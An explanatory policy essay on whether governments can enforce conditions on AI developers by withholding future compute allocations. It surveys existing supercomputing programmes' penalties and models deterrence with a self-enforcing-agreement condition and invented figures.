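# Future compute allocations as leverage over AI developers

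## Why does control over computing power weaken once it has been used?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit AI because they perform many calculations at the same time. A developer can buy these chips, rent them from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or seek government support. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a survey of government schemes for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes research machines for AI in Britain and the United States, supercomputers that European countries share, and subsidies and vouchers for commercial machines in India and in Chinese cities.

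A government that provides compute can ask for something in return, and Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore conditions on access. Enforcing a condition requires a consequence for breaching it. While a developer is using a government's machine, the operator can disconnect it. Once the compute has been used, the developer cannot give it back, so a government that discovers a breach at that point can only withhold something the developer has not yet received. The natural candidate is the next allocation, which is a stated amount of compute that a programme lets one recipient use in a stated period.

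### One grant, from award to incident report

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. In a training run, chips process a large body of text or images and gradually adjust the weights until the model performs well. Engineers save copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints, so that they don't have to start over after a crash. They usually measure this work in GPU-hours, with one GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour.

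In an invented case, a ministry awards a company 1,000 GPUs for 100 days, or 2.4 million GPU-hours. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a leading Nvidia chip costs about $5.60 an hour and runs at 30 per cent of its peak speed. On those figures (prices have moved since), the grant is worth some $13 million and provides about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly an eighth of the paper's figure for training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. In return, the company promises to submit a final report sixty days after the run, publish its results or the model's weights within six months, test the model for safety before any release, and notify the ministry whenever the released model causes a serious incident.

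Suppose the ministry learns on day 10 that the company is breaking the rules, and cuts it off. Even if the company has copied its latest checkpoint, it still needs 2.16 million GPU-hours from somewhere else to finish, which would cost about $12 million. If the ministry cuts it off on day 95 instead, the company needs only 120,000 GPU-hours, or about $670,000. The damage is probably larger at both dates, because 1,000 connected chips are hard to rent at short notice and moving a run takes engineering work. But the threat shrinks by 24,000 GPU-hours every day until none is left on day 101.

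Once training ends, the company has its finished weights. If the model has 30 billion of them at two bytes each, the file takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Almost all of the company's obligations fall due after the ministry has delivered all the compute, because nobody can report on a run that has not happened, and testers want the finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, observes that existing rules place the developer's obligations at the moment when training is complete. This is about the worst time for a supplier of compute, which has nothing left to withhold if the developer does not comply.

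If the company skips the tests and releases the model on day 150, the ministry can sue, demand the money value of the grant, or impose a fine if a law provides for one. It would have had the same remedies if it had given cash. It cannot take back the model or the computing that went into it.

The state could avoid this by never letting the weights leave its machines. Sastry and colleagues consider something similar for an international AI project that would pass its model only to licensed bodies, and they regard the secure transfer of weights as an extremely hard problem. Few companies seem likely to accept a grant that requires their product to stay in a ministry's data centre.

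### What makes compute a lever, and what is left of it

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, at its crudest by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, since anyone can count chips, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Its supply chain is also concentrated. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

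The same paper rates the trained model low on two of these four properties, detectability and quantifiability, because a single copy runs on a small amount of hardware and its owner can duplicate it at will. It rates the model medium on excludability, but this helps the ministry little, because only the company can exclude others while the weights stay private, and nobody can once the company publishes them.

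The model itself is highly concentrated, but that does not help with a copy that already exists. The concentration of the chip supply still helps after day 100, because it affects the company's next purchase. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even firms with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. A refusal hurts more in such a market. But most ministries are themselves customers in it. Chip companies and the states that can direct them control the bottleneck, and a ministry with one modest supercomputer gains from scarcity only as long as it has machines that others want.

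A developer can also do a good deal with a finished model using very little further compute. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new material, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For the invented company, that is under 24,000 GPU-hours, or less than one day on the ministry's cluster. In a more extreme case cited by Sastry and colleagues, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model with public weights, for $200 on one GPU. No state can police changes that need so little compute by withholding it.

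Most developers still need compute after training, sometimes more than before. Running a model to answer users is called inference. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs thousands, and Sastry and colleagues report an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 per cent of its AI workload. Extra inference can also make a model more capable, for instance by letting it reason for longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations that might, with ten thousand times as much compute at each use, perform like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>. The invented company's model is in the lower part of that range, so the company would have good reason to seek more compute.

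*Beyond Training* calls current compute governance "a governance of training" and argues that inference needs its own regime. This implies that a state that supplies compute keeps some leverage over a developer that wants to serve a large public from the state's machines, but very little over one that publishes its weights for users to run on their own hardware, or one that is content to run a few copies in-house.

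### Five ways to hand over the same compute

The ministry could have arranged its 2.4 million GPU-hours differently. A one-off grant delivers them all at once. A renewable allocation does too, but the company may apply again next year. A staged allocation comes in instalments, with a review, or gate, of how the company used each one before it receives the next. In an escrowed allocation, the ministry reserves part of the compute for the company and releases it only when stated conditions are met. A revocable lease gives the company continuing access that the ministry may end.

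| Arrangement | First run uses (GPU-hours) | State still holds the day after | What the company must do to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off grant | 2.4 million | Nothing | – |
| Renewable allocation | 2.4 million | Nothing set aside; perhaps an award next year | Apply again and win |
| Staged allocation | 0.6 million | 1.8 million, in three instalments | Pass a gate before each |
| Escrowed allocation | 1.8 million | 0.6 million | Meet conditions fixed at the award |
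| Revocable lease | 2.4 million | The rest of the term | Avoid giving cause for notice |

A renewable allocation gives a company less reason to keep its promises than it might seem. The company could keep them all and still lose next year's competition, or break them and still win if the reviewers never look at its record.

Staging gives the ministry computing power to withhold if the company doesn't meet its demands, at least early on. But after the fourth instalment the ministry has nothing left to withhold, just as with a one-off grant, and the incident reports are still to come. Escrow addresses that problem more directly, because the ministry can make the last 600,000 GPU-hours conditional on the safety tests themselves. The term is slightly misleading, because GPU-hours can't be stored and an hour in which a chip stands idle is lost. The ministry is actually holding a claim on its own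 future machine time, and it has to make sure that the machines are free when the company qualifies. A programme could easily combine the two methods by staging the first three instalments and putting the fourth in escrow.

Sastry and colleagues sketch a public "compute reserve" that would buy most advanced chips and review the state of AI safety about every six months. After an unfavourable review, it might let buyers have half of what they had ordered and keep the other half for at least another six months. They acknowledge that a reserve could slow further progress but would not reverse past progress or reduce the compute that developers already had, which is the same limit the ministry faces. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention the use most relevant here, reducing the flow of compute to a developer "as a penalty for past violations", but they give it only one sentence and do not work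 out when such a penalty would deter anyone.

A large commercial example of a revocable lease comes from May 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rented a data centre with some 220,000 GPUs from SpaceX, whose owner Elon Musk runs a competing AI business. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, which draws on Anthropic's stock-market filing, the ordinary exit terms prevent either side from cancelling the two agreements until January and March 2027 respectively. After that, either side may cancel on 90 days' notice.

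In ninety days, the ministry's 1,000 chips provide 2.16 million GPU-hours, nine-tenths of the hypothetical grant, so a company that received notice on the first day of its run could very nearly finish. To restrain a developer, a lease needs a much shorter notice period for serious breaches. Even then, the landlord recovers only the machines. Sastry and colleagues describe a more speculative device with a similar limit, a licence built into the chip that a regulator would renew periodically and without which the chip would slow down or stop. Unlike a lease, it would reach hardware that the developer owns outright, but the developer could still copy the weights to other chips.

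How much a refusal hurts on day 101 depends on how much compute is still to come and how much the developer needs it. The ministry partly controls the amount still to come, and the table shows how far that amount can vary for the same total. The developer's need is mostly outside the ministry's control. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion, but that is only about 13 per cent of the roughly $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, that IBTimes UK reports from the same filing. A start-up with no other machines might concede a lot to get 600,000 GPU-hours that a company of that size would hardly miss.

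## What do public computing programmes withhold today?

Some public supercomputing centres already make a team's next allocation depend on what it did after using up the last one. One example is Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, one of two US Department of Energy laboratories that share very large machines with outside researchers. Under the department's ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), teams receive computing time from July to June and then owe an end-of-project report, which was due on 15 August for the year that ended in June 2026. *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting*, published by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), explains what happens if the report is more than 15 days late. ALCF blocks any new ALCC project with the same principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project and answers for it) or the same co-investigators. If the new project is already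 running, its members can no longer submit jobs. If Argonne has not yet set it up, it stops doing so.

The hypothetical ministry had nothing left to withhold on day 101, but Argonne can still withhold next year's machine time. Few scientists would give that up to avoid writing a report. A company could in principle get around the rule by applying again with a different employee in charge, because the block applies to named people.

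Argonne also penalises teams while their projects are running. If a quarterly report is more than 30 days late, the project's leader and users can't submit jobs, and after 90 days they lose their accounts. Argonne lifts these penalties within three business days of receiving the report, and anyone it suspends may appeal to the facility's director.

The other laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, has barely changed its rule on late reports in over a decade. Under the *Project Reporting Policy* archived in 2013, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) suspended a project's jobs when a quarterly report was one month late and its users' logins when the report was three months late. OLCF still publishes the same text under the same version number, and applies it to both industrial and non-profit investigators. The login suspension covers all of the facility's machines and everyone on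 the late project, so a scientist can lose access to a second project because a colleague's report on the first is late. The policy mentions no appeal. OLCF threatens a broader penalty for misuse of its machines, the loss of Department of Energy allocations.

INCITE, which distributes up to 60 per cent of the time on both laboratories' machines, makes awards for one to three years and requires teams with multi-year awards to apply for renewal every year. INCITE (2024) asks reviewers whether the team has met its milestones, is on track for the next ones and has kept to its original plan. INCITE says it has declined some renewals, often because a team had changed its plan or made too little progress. A committee of laboratory directors and managers decides, and it considers appeals only for procedural or clerical errors. Only a quarter to a third of new proposals succeed, so a team that loses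 its renewal can't count on winning a new award. But reviewers judge scientific progress, which a team could make while breaking a promise about safety.

### From research teams to companies

EuroHPC, through which the European Union and 32 countries share supercomputers, has made a similar threat to companies. Its 2024 call for AI projects was open to start-ups and larger firms as well as public bodies. Successful applicants got a year of computing and then had three months to submit a final report. If they missed that deadline, EuroHPC could disqualify future proposals from any member of the research group. That closes the gap in Argonne's rule, at least for colleagues on the same project, but the call did not set a length for the ban or provide for an appeal. Applicants also had to promise not to use their results for military purposes, though the call set no penalty for breaking that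 promise.

Companies now apply to EuroHPC's AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with support services. EuroHPC JU still expects users to acknowledge the machines in their publications, help with publicity events and submit a report after each allocation. Its general guidance mentions no penalty but refers applicants to each call's documents, which may still include the threat of disqualification. The entry-level route comes with a final-report template (EuroHPC JU, *Playground Access AI Factories*). Large Scale access, the most valuable route for a model developer, provides more than 50,000 GPU-hours for up to a year (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories Access Calls*). An Industrial Innovation Group selects those projects (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

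Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public machines that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, has a rule that resembles staging. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, ran an "Innovator" route for projects of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, open to businesses of any size. UKRI releases the full award only after the applicant has shown that its intended use is feasible and scalable (UKRI, 2025). Applicants are supposed to show this with a smaller award beforehand, but if they haven't had one, the first month of the new award serves as the test.

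This gate comes early and concerns whether the project works on the machine. The guidance describes no later gate, whereas South Korea's competition for national AI models has staged reviews. The selection criteria for at least one UKRI scheme for larger projects, the *AIRR compute opportunity AI for Science*, also include applicants' previous use of GPUs. A bad record might therefore count against an applicant, but no published rule requires this.

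British start-ups have had separate access to public compute through Sovereign AI, a government venture that also invests in them. The first round of its *Offer Beyond Investment* made up to 1 million GPU-hours available to each company, enough to occupy the ministry's 1,000 chips for about six weeks. Sovereign AI carries out due diligence on the companies and expects them to obey the law, including copyright law. Its public offer includes no reporting duty, penalty or appeal. Individual agreements may well contain more, as they do at UKRI, which puts the terms of an award in the offer letter.

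The government has less leverage over companies that receive credits for commercial clouds. In its *Cloud access call* (2026), Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade offered about 20 small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 of credits each. It expects them to take part in surveys and interviews about their progress, but lets them withdraw from the evaluation at any time. A firm that breaks the service's operating procedures, however, exposes its users to civil and criminal liability, including possible imprisonment. Davies and Vipra mention government oversight to prevent misuse or resale of the commercial compute that India subsidises, but they describe no deadline, penalty or appeal.

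Isambard-AI users must also accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*. They agree to publish useful results, avoid commercial use, and comply with the EU AI Act and any British AI law that applies to them. (The commercial ban seems to conflict with UKRI's routes for firms developing products, though presumably the offer letters resolve this.) The university may suspend access if it or UKRI thinks a user is breaking the terms, and may terminate access for a material breach. Both powers concern current access, and the terms do not bar a user who breaks them from applying again. The terms provide no appeal.

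UKRI imposes stricter terms on the University of Bristol than the university imposes on Isambard-AI's users. The grant terms in the university's *Schedule 1* allow UKRI to demand a final report within three months of the end of the grant. UKRI will not consider further applications from the grant holder while that report is overdue. It can also ask for information about outcomes for up to seven years after the grant ends. A compute programme could adopt both clauses, and seven years would cover much of the period in which a released model might cause an incident.

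The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a charity, lends a computing cluster to researchers and reviews their projects every four months, in February, June and October, shortly after the deadlines of the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers can get access until the next review or the one after it. At each review, the project's leader must submit an update to keep access, and anyone who wants an extension has to show what the team has produced. CAIS temporarily or permanently suspends people who use the cluster for anything other than approved safety research. It doesn't publish an appeal procedure.

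| Programme | What the user owes | What the user can lose | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCC at Argonne | End-of-project report by mid-August | The new project, once the report is 15 days late | ALCF | To the facility's director |
| Oak Ridge | Quarterly reports | Jobs after one month, logins after three | OLCF | None stated |
| INCITE, multi-year awards | Progress on milestones each year | Next year's time | INCITE awards committee | For procedural or clerical errors |
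| EuroHPC's 2024 AI call | Final report within three months | Possibly all future proposals by the group | EuroHPC JU | None stated |
| AIRR Innovator route | Proof of feasibility, in the first month if not before | The rest of the award | UKRI or the ministry | None stated |
| Isambard-AI | Publication, no commercial use, obedience to AI law | Current access | University of Bristol, with UKRI | None stated |
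| CAIS cluster | Research update at each review point | Continued access | CAIS staff | None stated |

### Which promises the penalties protect

Most of the penalties that extend beyond the current project enforce reporting requirements. This makes administrative sense because the laboratories have to account for their machines. ALCF, for example, requires reports from its users partly because it must report on their progress in turn. A missing report is also easy to prove, since it has a due date and nobody has to judge its quality. The researcher can correct the lapse by sending the report, whereas a company that has published an untested model can't put that right by testing it a month later.

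Programmes are vaguer about how they enforce rules on what researchers do with their results. The OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024) obliges investigators to supply copies of their publications and credit the facility in them, but the OLCF's schedule of penalties covers only late reports. INCITE lets companies keep their results to themselves if they pay the full cost of the computing. This works without any later penalty because the company has to choose at the start.

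None of these published rules makes a later allocation depend on safety testing, incident reports or how a developer releases a model. Bristol's terms come closest, since a user that breaches AI law could lose access to Isambard-AI. If the invented company had trained its model there and skipped the promised tests on day 150, the university could have closed its account, but the company would no longer have needed it. CAIS does enforce a safety rule about research topics, which excludes work that improves an AI system's general capabilities, but a researcher could follow that rule and still publish something dangerous.

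There is also little evidence of how often operators carry out these threats. INCITE's remark about declined renewals includes no number and concerns progress and changes of plan. ALCF, OLCF and EuroHPC describe their penalties without saying how many projects they have blocked or applicants they have disqualified. Their rules show that a public operator can tie future compute to past conduct, but not whether researchers would file their reports without the threat.

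### Taking back unused time

The American programmes withhold compute far more systematically when a team has been too slow to use it. If an INCITE project at Oak Ridge has used less than 10 per cent of its allocation by 1 May, OLCF can take up to 30 per cent of what remains. If the project has still used less than 10 per cent by 1 September, OLCF can take up to 75 per cent of the remainder. The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets out similar cuts for ALCC projects on 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027.

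Teams use their time very unevenly, which is a real problem for the operators. According to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, only 27 per cent of projects at the department's computing centre in Berkeley, California, were on pace on 1 April 2024 to use at least 90 per cent of their initial award by the end of the year. Another 7.3 per cent had already used that much, and this share rose to 23.9 per cent by October. Without redistribution, some teams would run out while others had time they would never use, and the queues would grow towards the end of the year.

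However, these rules favour developers that use their compute quickly, which is the wrong incentive if later compute is to serve as leverage. Suppose the invented company held its 2.4 million GPU-hours under the ALCC rules. By 1 November it has used 480,000, or 20 per cent, and it pauses training until outside testers have examined an early version of the model. The department removes 15 per cent of the unused balance, which is 288,000 GPU-hours. If the company is still waiting on 1 March, it loses half of what is left, another 816,000. It has then lost 46 per cent of its original award by pausing. A competitor that used its whole allocation by the end of October would lose nothing, and the department would have nothing left to withhold from it.

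Britain encourages firms to use their compute quickly by letting them request more. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Rapid Access route for small and medium-sized firms, which gives a company 20,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. The company can request 50 per cent more once it has used over 90 per cent of them, if enough time remains. The effect on safety is probably negligible at this scale, since the ministry's cluster would use up the basic award in 20 hours, but the same bonus on an award of a million GPU-hours would matter more.

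Usage figures do not distinguish slow use from a deliberate pause, so a programme with safety gates would need another way to tell them apart. ALCC already lets investigators request an exemption up to a week before each cut, and a pending safety review would be a sensible ground for one. NERSC handles this more neatly by measuring each project against the quarterly usage that the team forecast in its proposal, so a team that planned a quiet quarter for testing would not fall behind. CAIS avoids the problem because it grants access for a period without limiting GPU-hours, so its researchers have no balance to lose by waiting, although their access period still runs out.

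Some programmes lack the spare machine time that escrow requires. INCITE allocates all its time when it announces the year's awards, so even a team that wins an appeal has to wait until some becomes free. By contrast, time that NERSC removes goes back into reserves, which Department of Energy managers redistribute at their discretion. A reserve like that could provide time for a company that passes its tests late.

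### The case for asking more

Davies and Vipra favour conditions on access to public machines because private companies might otherwise train models at public expense and capture most of the benefit. They suggest that users might have to publish their findings and share their trained models, but could still build commercial products on them. They also suggest safety testing requirements, which regulators and standards bodies would help to write.

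Public computing programmes are cautious about imposing conditions, since onerous ones could deter valuable research. A developer with other sources of compute can decline the grant, leaving the government with neither the model nor the tests. Because nobody can recall published weights, a programme meant to promote both openness and safety would have to require the tests before publication.

Davies and Vipra do not propose a penalty for users who break these conditions, and they describe the specific mechanisms as underdeveloped. They do propose linking allocation to environmental conduct: facilities might give priority to users with efficient workloads and require reports on energy consumption. An operator can read energy use off its own meters, but it has no similar way to measure what a company does with a finished model. Davies and Vipra note that many of the relevant levers belong to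 research funders, universities and regulators. If a regulator discovered that the invented company had skipped its tests, someone would have to tell the committee that awards next year's compute, and none of the programmes described here publishes a procedure for that.

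## When does losing the next allocation cost more than a breach gains?

If the committee heard about the skipped tests and refused the company next year's compute, the refusal would come too late to get the tests done. The threat of refusal helps only if the company considers it when deciding whether to test, by comparing what it gains now from breaking its promise with what it expects to lose later. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) describes the general case, in which a party leaves a relationship if and only if the current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. An agreement is self-enforcing when each side keeps it only because continuing is worth more to that side than stopping.

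### One allocation left to come

The gain from breach, B, is whatever the company saves or earns by breaking an obligation. In the invented case, the company makes $30 million by skipping the tests and releasing its model four months early.

The renewal value, V, is how much more the next allocation is worth to the company than its best alternative, minus the cost of complying. Suppose the ministry now offers 1,200 GPUs for a year, or 10.5 million GPU-hours. Renting them at the earlier price of $5.60 an hour would cost about $59 million, so a company that would otherwise rent the same chips saves that much. If next year's tests and reports cost it $9 million, V is about $50 million. A company that can get cheaper chips elsewhere has a lower V, even though the ministry spends the same amount on its allocation.

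The weight given to the next period, d, is 0.9, so the company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Interest accounts for some of the difference, and the rest reflects the risk that the ministry closes the programme or the company fails before then. Salmi (2024) models a repeated game that stops as soon as either player leaves, and shows that the weight on the future is the product of the two players' chances of staying. If the ministry and the company each have a 95 per cent chance of still being there next year, d is about 0.9 before accounting for interest.

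The remaining terms are the probabilities of renewal, c after compliance and b after a breach. Here c is 0.9 and b is 0.4.

If the company complies, the next allocation is worth dcV to it today, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × $50 million, or $40.5 million. If it breaches, it gets $30 million at once and still has a chance of renewal worth dbV, or $18 million. That makes $48 million, so it skips the tests. Compliance pays only if dcV is at least as large as B + dbV, which rearranges to:

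B ≤ d(c − b)V

With these figures, the right-hand side is $22.5 million. The ministry's next allocation is worth $50 million to the company, but the prospect of losing it deters only breaches that would gain the company less than $22.5 million.

### What determines the renewal gap

The loss from a breach depends mostly on the renewal gap, c − b, which is how much more likely a company is to win the next allocation if it keeps its promise than if it breaks it. A company may win the next allocation despite a breach or lose it despite complying, so the strength of the ministry's threat depends on the size of this gap.

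For a breach to cost the company its renewal, the ministry has to discover it before the next decision and then be willing to refuse. Call the probabilities of these two steps q and p. If either step fails, the company competes like everyone else and wins with probability c. So b = c(1 − qp), and the gap is:

c − b = c × q × p

A 70 per cent chance of discovery and an 80 per cent chance of refusal give a b of about 0.4, as in the example. Together they mean that the company gets away with nearly half of its breaches, even though neither figure looks bad on its own. Governments are often unwilling to make such refusals, so p may well be lower.

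The gap cannot be larger than c, an honest company's chance of winning the next award, because a threat cannot take away a chance the company never had. Luck in selection lowers c. If the next award depended on a contest as selective as INCITE's, the gap could not exceed about a third, even if the ministry discovered and punished every breach. Mistakes also lower c, which makes honesty less valuable. A reviewer might wrongly find an honest company in breach, or the ministry might promise renewal and then run out of machine time.

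### Renewal without a fixed end

A company that hopes to stay in the programme for years has more to lose than one allocation. Let W be the value of having a place at the start of a year. The company gets V from this year's allocation and has probability c of keeping its place next year, when the place is again worth W, discounted by a factor d. So W = V + dcW, which gives W = V/(1 − dc). In the example, W is $50 million divided by 0.19, or about $263 million. A company that doesn't breach can expect ten allocations on average, including the current one, and after discounting they are worth a little over five times the current one.

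Replacing V with W in the earlier condition gives:

B ≤ d(c − b)V / (1 − dc)

The ministry can now deter breaches worth up to about $118 million, and the company runs its tests. Breaching every year would not help the company, because even if each breach gained it that much, it would end up with the same $263 million as if it had never breached.

This calculation assumes that the terms stay the same and that a company that loses its place never returns. It also needs a future without a known last round, since nothing follows the final allocation. (*Refundable Deposits* (2026) shows that voluntary deposits with a neutral intermediary can restore cooperation when the end is in sight.)

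The result is sensitive to each term. Each row of the table after the first two shows the open-ended case with one change.

| Case | Value of a place ($ million) | Largest gain from breach deterred ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One further allocation | 50 | 22.5 |
| Open-ended renewal | 263 | 118 |
| Renewal by contest (c = 0.5, b = 0.2) | 91 | 24.5 |
| Better outside option (V = 10) | 53 | 23.7 |
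| Shaky programme (d = 0.6) | 109 | 32.6 |

The threat is four-fifths weaker in the contest than in the open-ended case, even though the ministry is slightly more likely to discover and punish a breach (60 per cent rather than 56). Luck narrows the gap from 0.5 to 0.3. It also shortens the future that the company is protecting, because even an honest company can expect only two allocations in all. A ministry that holds an open competition every year to keep standards high therefore loses leverage.

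An outside option, meaning compute the company can buy, build or borrow if the state refuses it more, has about the same effect. If another supplier offered the company the same chips for $40 million less than the market price, V would fall from $50 million to $10 million and the threat would weaken in proportion. With both the contest and the better offer, the ministry could deter only breaches worth less than $5 million.

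More patience helps in some of these cases. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves that two agents who repeat a contract indefinitely can sustain compliance if they are patient enough and each can credibly threaten to stop cooperating. For the invented company, solving the open-ended condition for d gives a minimum of B/[(c − b)V + cB]. That minimum is about 0.58 in the basic open-ended case, 0.94 with the outside option and 1 in the contest, so in the contest a company that discounts the future at all will skip the tests. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agents keep playing whatever happens, while an honest developer can lose the contest.

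### Where the condition comes from

The inequality is a simplified version of results that economists derived for employers, lenders and suppliers. How well it applies to compute depends partly on whether the assumptions behind those results hold there too.

Telser's parties have no outside enforcer. In a 1987 chapter with the same title, he explains that the injured party's only recourse after discovering a violation is to end the agreement, and that no third party decides whether the violation was wilful or accidental. A ministry, by contrast, may also be able to sue or impose a fine, and the expected fine reduces B. An even chance of paying $20 million would lower the company's gain from $30 million to $20 million, and a single further allocation would then be enough to deter it.

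A buyer can also choose between fines and renewal to discipline a supplier. *Contingent Penalty and Contingent Renewal Supply Contracts in High-Tech Industry* (2021) finds that its renewable contracts do better than similar informal agreements on price, especially when the parties value future profits highly. This matches the role of d here, since renewal is a weak tool against a start-up that expects to run out of money soon.

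The closest parallel to withholding compute is a lender who refuses further finance. In *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) consider investors who commit to stop funding a firm if it performs badly. The investors can't see what the firm earns, so it could always claim to have had a bad year and keep the money. In *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, Bolton (2014) describes their solution as a "carrot": the firm gets the new loans it needs to stay in business if it repays the old ones. Here B is the money the firm could hide, and V is the profit it could make with the next loan.

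Bolton contrasts this with models by Oliver Hart and John Moore, in which the lender threatens to liquidate a firm that doesn't repay. A supplier of compute can't do that, because used GPU-hours leave no collateral. It can only offer more compute in the future. In Bolton and Scharfstein's model, the offer of future funding works because the firm cannot continue without it. Bolton also discusses borrowers who can go to a second group of lenders without the first group's consent. Lenders try to prevent this with clauses in the loan contract, but these generally bind only the borrower and are costly to monitor. A ministry that forbade its developers to take compute from anyone else would have the same problem, since the ban would not bind other suppliers.

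In these lending models, the investor can usually commit to its side. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) instead covers agreements that no court enforces, so the party that promises a bonus may refuse to pay it. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review, Levin showed that the best such agreement can have the same terms in every period, and that the discretionary bonus cannot exceed the discounted future surplus, d(s − s̄)/(1 − d), where s is the joint surplus per period and s̄ is what the parties would have if they separated.

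When compliance guarantees renewal and a breach rules it out, c is 1 and b is 0, and the open-ended condition takes the same form, B ≤ dV/(1 − d). The ministry could then deter a gain of up to $450 million. Uncertain detection, reluctance to punish and luck therefore remove nearly three-quarters of its possible leverage in the example. V is the developer's benefit alone, while Levin counts both sides' surplus, because the party making the promise must also prefer to keep the relationship going. A ministry that gets little from a programme has little reason to honour its promise of renewal, and developers who suspect this will expect a lower c. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) had already worked out which wages and levels of performance a firm and an employee can sustain through an implicit contract. That too requires the relationship to be worth more to them than what they could get by ending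 it.

*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002) lies between the two approaches and perhaps fits a compute grant best. In Ray's model, the principal can commit to the current agreement but not to later ones, and the agent can break even the current one. Similarly, a ministry that has signed this year's award will normally deliver it, but the developer has to trust the ministry for next year's. Ray finds that every efficient sequence of agreements must settle, after a finite number of rounds, into the continuation that is best for the agent. A ministry in this position should therefore save its most generous terms for developers who have already behaved well for some time.

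All of this is easier if both sides know what the relationship is worth. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) studies a principal who has private information about her outside option. It shows that if she has the bargaining power, she wants to understate that option, which lets her promise strong incentives and then go back on them. In a compute programme, the developer is more likely to have the private information. It has reason to exaggerate its need when it applies for compute and its alternatives when the ministry threatens to cut it off, so the ministry may not know whether V is 50 or 10.

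Bolton himself complains that such theories give practitioners no method they can use, and this condition has the same problem. A ministry can look up the rental price of its chips, but it has to guess at B, and it can learn b only by watching what happens to developers that break the rules. The condition is more useful for showing which changes would help than for calculating whether a particular threat will work.

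### Four breaches

The same allocation can protect well against one breach and hardly at all against another. The table uses invented figures for the gain and the renewal gap, and the same values of d, c and V as the basic example.

| Breach | Gain ($ million) | Renewal gap | One more allocation deters ($ million) | Open-ended renewal deters ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | 0.1 | 0.9 | 40.5 | 213 |
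| Skipped safety test | 30 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 118 |
| Withheld weights | 100 | 0.63 | 28 | 149 |
| Unauthorised release of a dangerous model | 200 | 0.9 | 40.5 | 213 |

A late report saves the company a few weeks of staff time. The ministry can block the next award automatically, as Argonne does, so the gap is as large as c allows. The prospective loss is at least 400 times the gain. A much milder penalty would probably be enough, and most late reports presumably come from disorganised teams that never compared the loss with the gain.

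A skipped safety test is harder to deter because the gain is larger and the ministry may not find out. The ministry can ask for the results, but a company could run a weaker test than it promised or leave out the bad answers. Detection depends on whether the ministry or an independent body can repeat the test. If it can, q might rise from 0.7 to nearly 1, which would widen the gap to about 0.72. The threat of losing even one further allocation would then deter a gain of $32 million, which it fails to do when q is 0.7, and this improvement would require no extra compute.

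Withholding the weights means keeping a model private after promising to publish it. Anyone can see that the company has missed the deadline, so detection is certain. The ministry might still renew the allocation, because the company may claim that publication would be dangerous, and it may be right. The table uses a 70 per cent chance of refusal. Losing one allocation would not deter a company that expects $100 million from keeping its model exclusive, but losing its place would. Unusually, the company can still put this breach right, and the ministry can hold back compute until it publishes the weights. As competitors catch up with the model, the company gains less from keeping it private, but the public also benefits less from its release.

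The table assumes that the ministry notices an unauthorised release immediately and always punishes it. Even then, the release falls only $13 million short of being worthwhile for the company. The release may also make future allocations less valuable to the company, because a model that brings in customers and investors would let it buy compute on better terms. If V fell to $10 million as a result, losing open-ended renewal would cost the company only $43 million, against a gain of $200 million, so the threat would do little to deter a company that foresaw this.

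### When the ministry finds out too late

The calculations so far assume that the ministry has a chance to discover a breach before its next decision. But evidence of a faked safety test might take years to emerge, perhaps through a former employee or an accident, and in the meantime the company keeps its normal chance of renewal. Each annual decision that passes before the breach can come to light multiplies the threat by dc, or 0.81, because the company discounts later losses and may already have lost its place for other reasons.

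The $118 million threat falls to $96 million if the breach comes to light after one allocation decision has passed, to $63 million after three, and to $27 million after seven. That last figure is less than the company gains by skipping the tests, so a seven-year duty to report outcomes, like the one in UKRI's grant terms, might not be enough by itself. Delay weakens the threat much faster in the contest, where it falls by more than half after a single round, from $24.5 million to $11 million. With only one allocation left, a breach that comes to light after the award costs the company nothing.

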